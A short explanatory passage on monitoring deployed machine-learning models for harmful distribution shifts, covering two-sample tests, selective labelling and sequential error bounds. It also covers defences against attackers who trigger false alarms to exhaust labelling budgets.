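For rare attacks, it is better to start with the most unusual inputs. KS(conf)'s filter and the classifier two-sample test can both be used to choose them. Rabanser and colleagues also tried to find inputs whose removal would greatly raise the p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

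They had more success labelling the inputs that the classifier two-sample test picked out. In their experiments, labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the inputs was enough to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, which would mean 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. They acknowledge that a deployed system may have no one available to supply correct labels. The error rate on the selected inputs also can't be used as an estimate for the whole batch, because the selected inputs tend to be unusual.

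When correct labels arrive regularly, the operator can monitor errors directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* uses sequential bounds to raise an alarm when a model's error has risen by more than an acceptable amount. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a related approach that filters for shifts that reduce performance, so it should raise fewer alarms about harmless changes.

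An attacker may also trigger alarms on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that false data can use up the time and money available for labelling, even if the experts doing the labelling recognise every example as malicious. An operator should therefore limit how much labelling follows each alarm, and keep some of the budget for random checks that don't depend on the monitor.

Automatic retraining should pause, and the flagged batch should stay out of the reference sample, until someone has explained the change.
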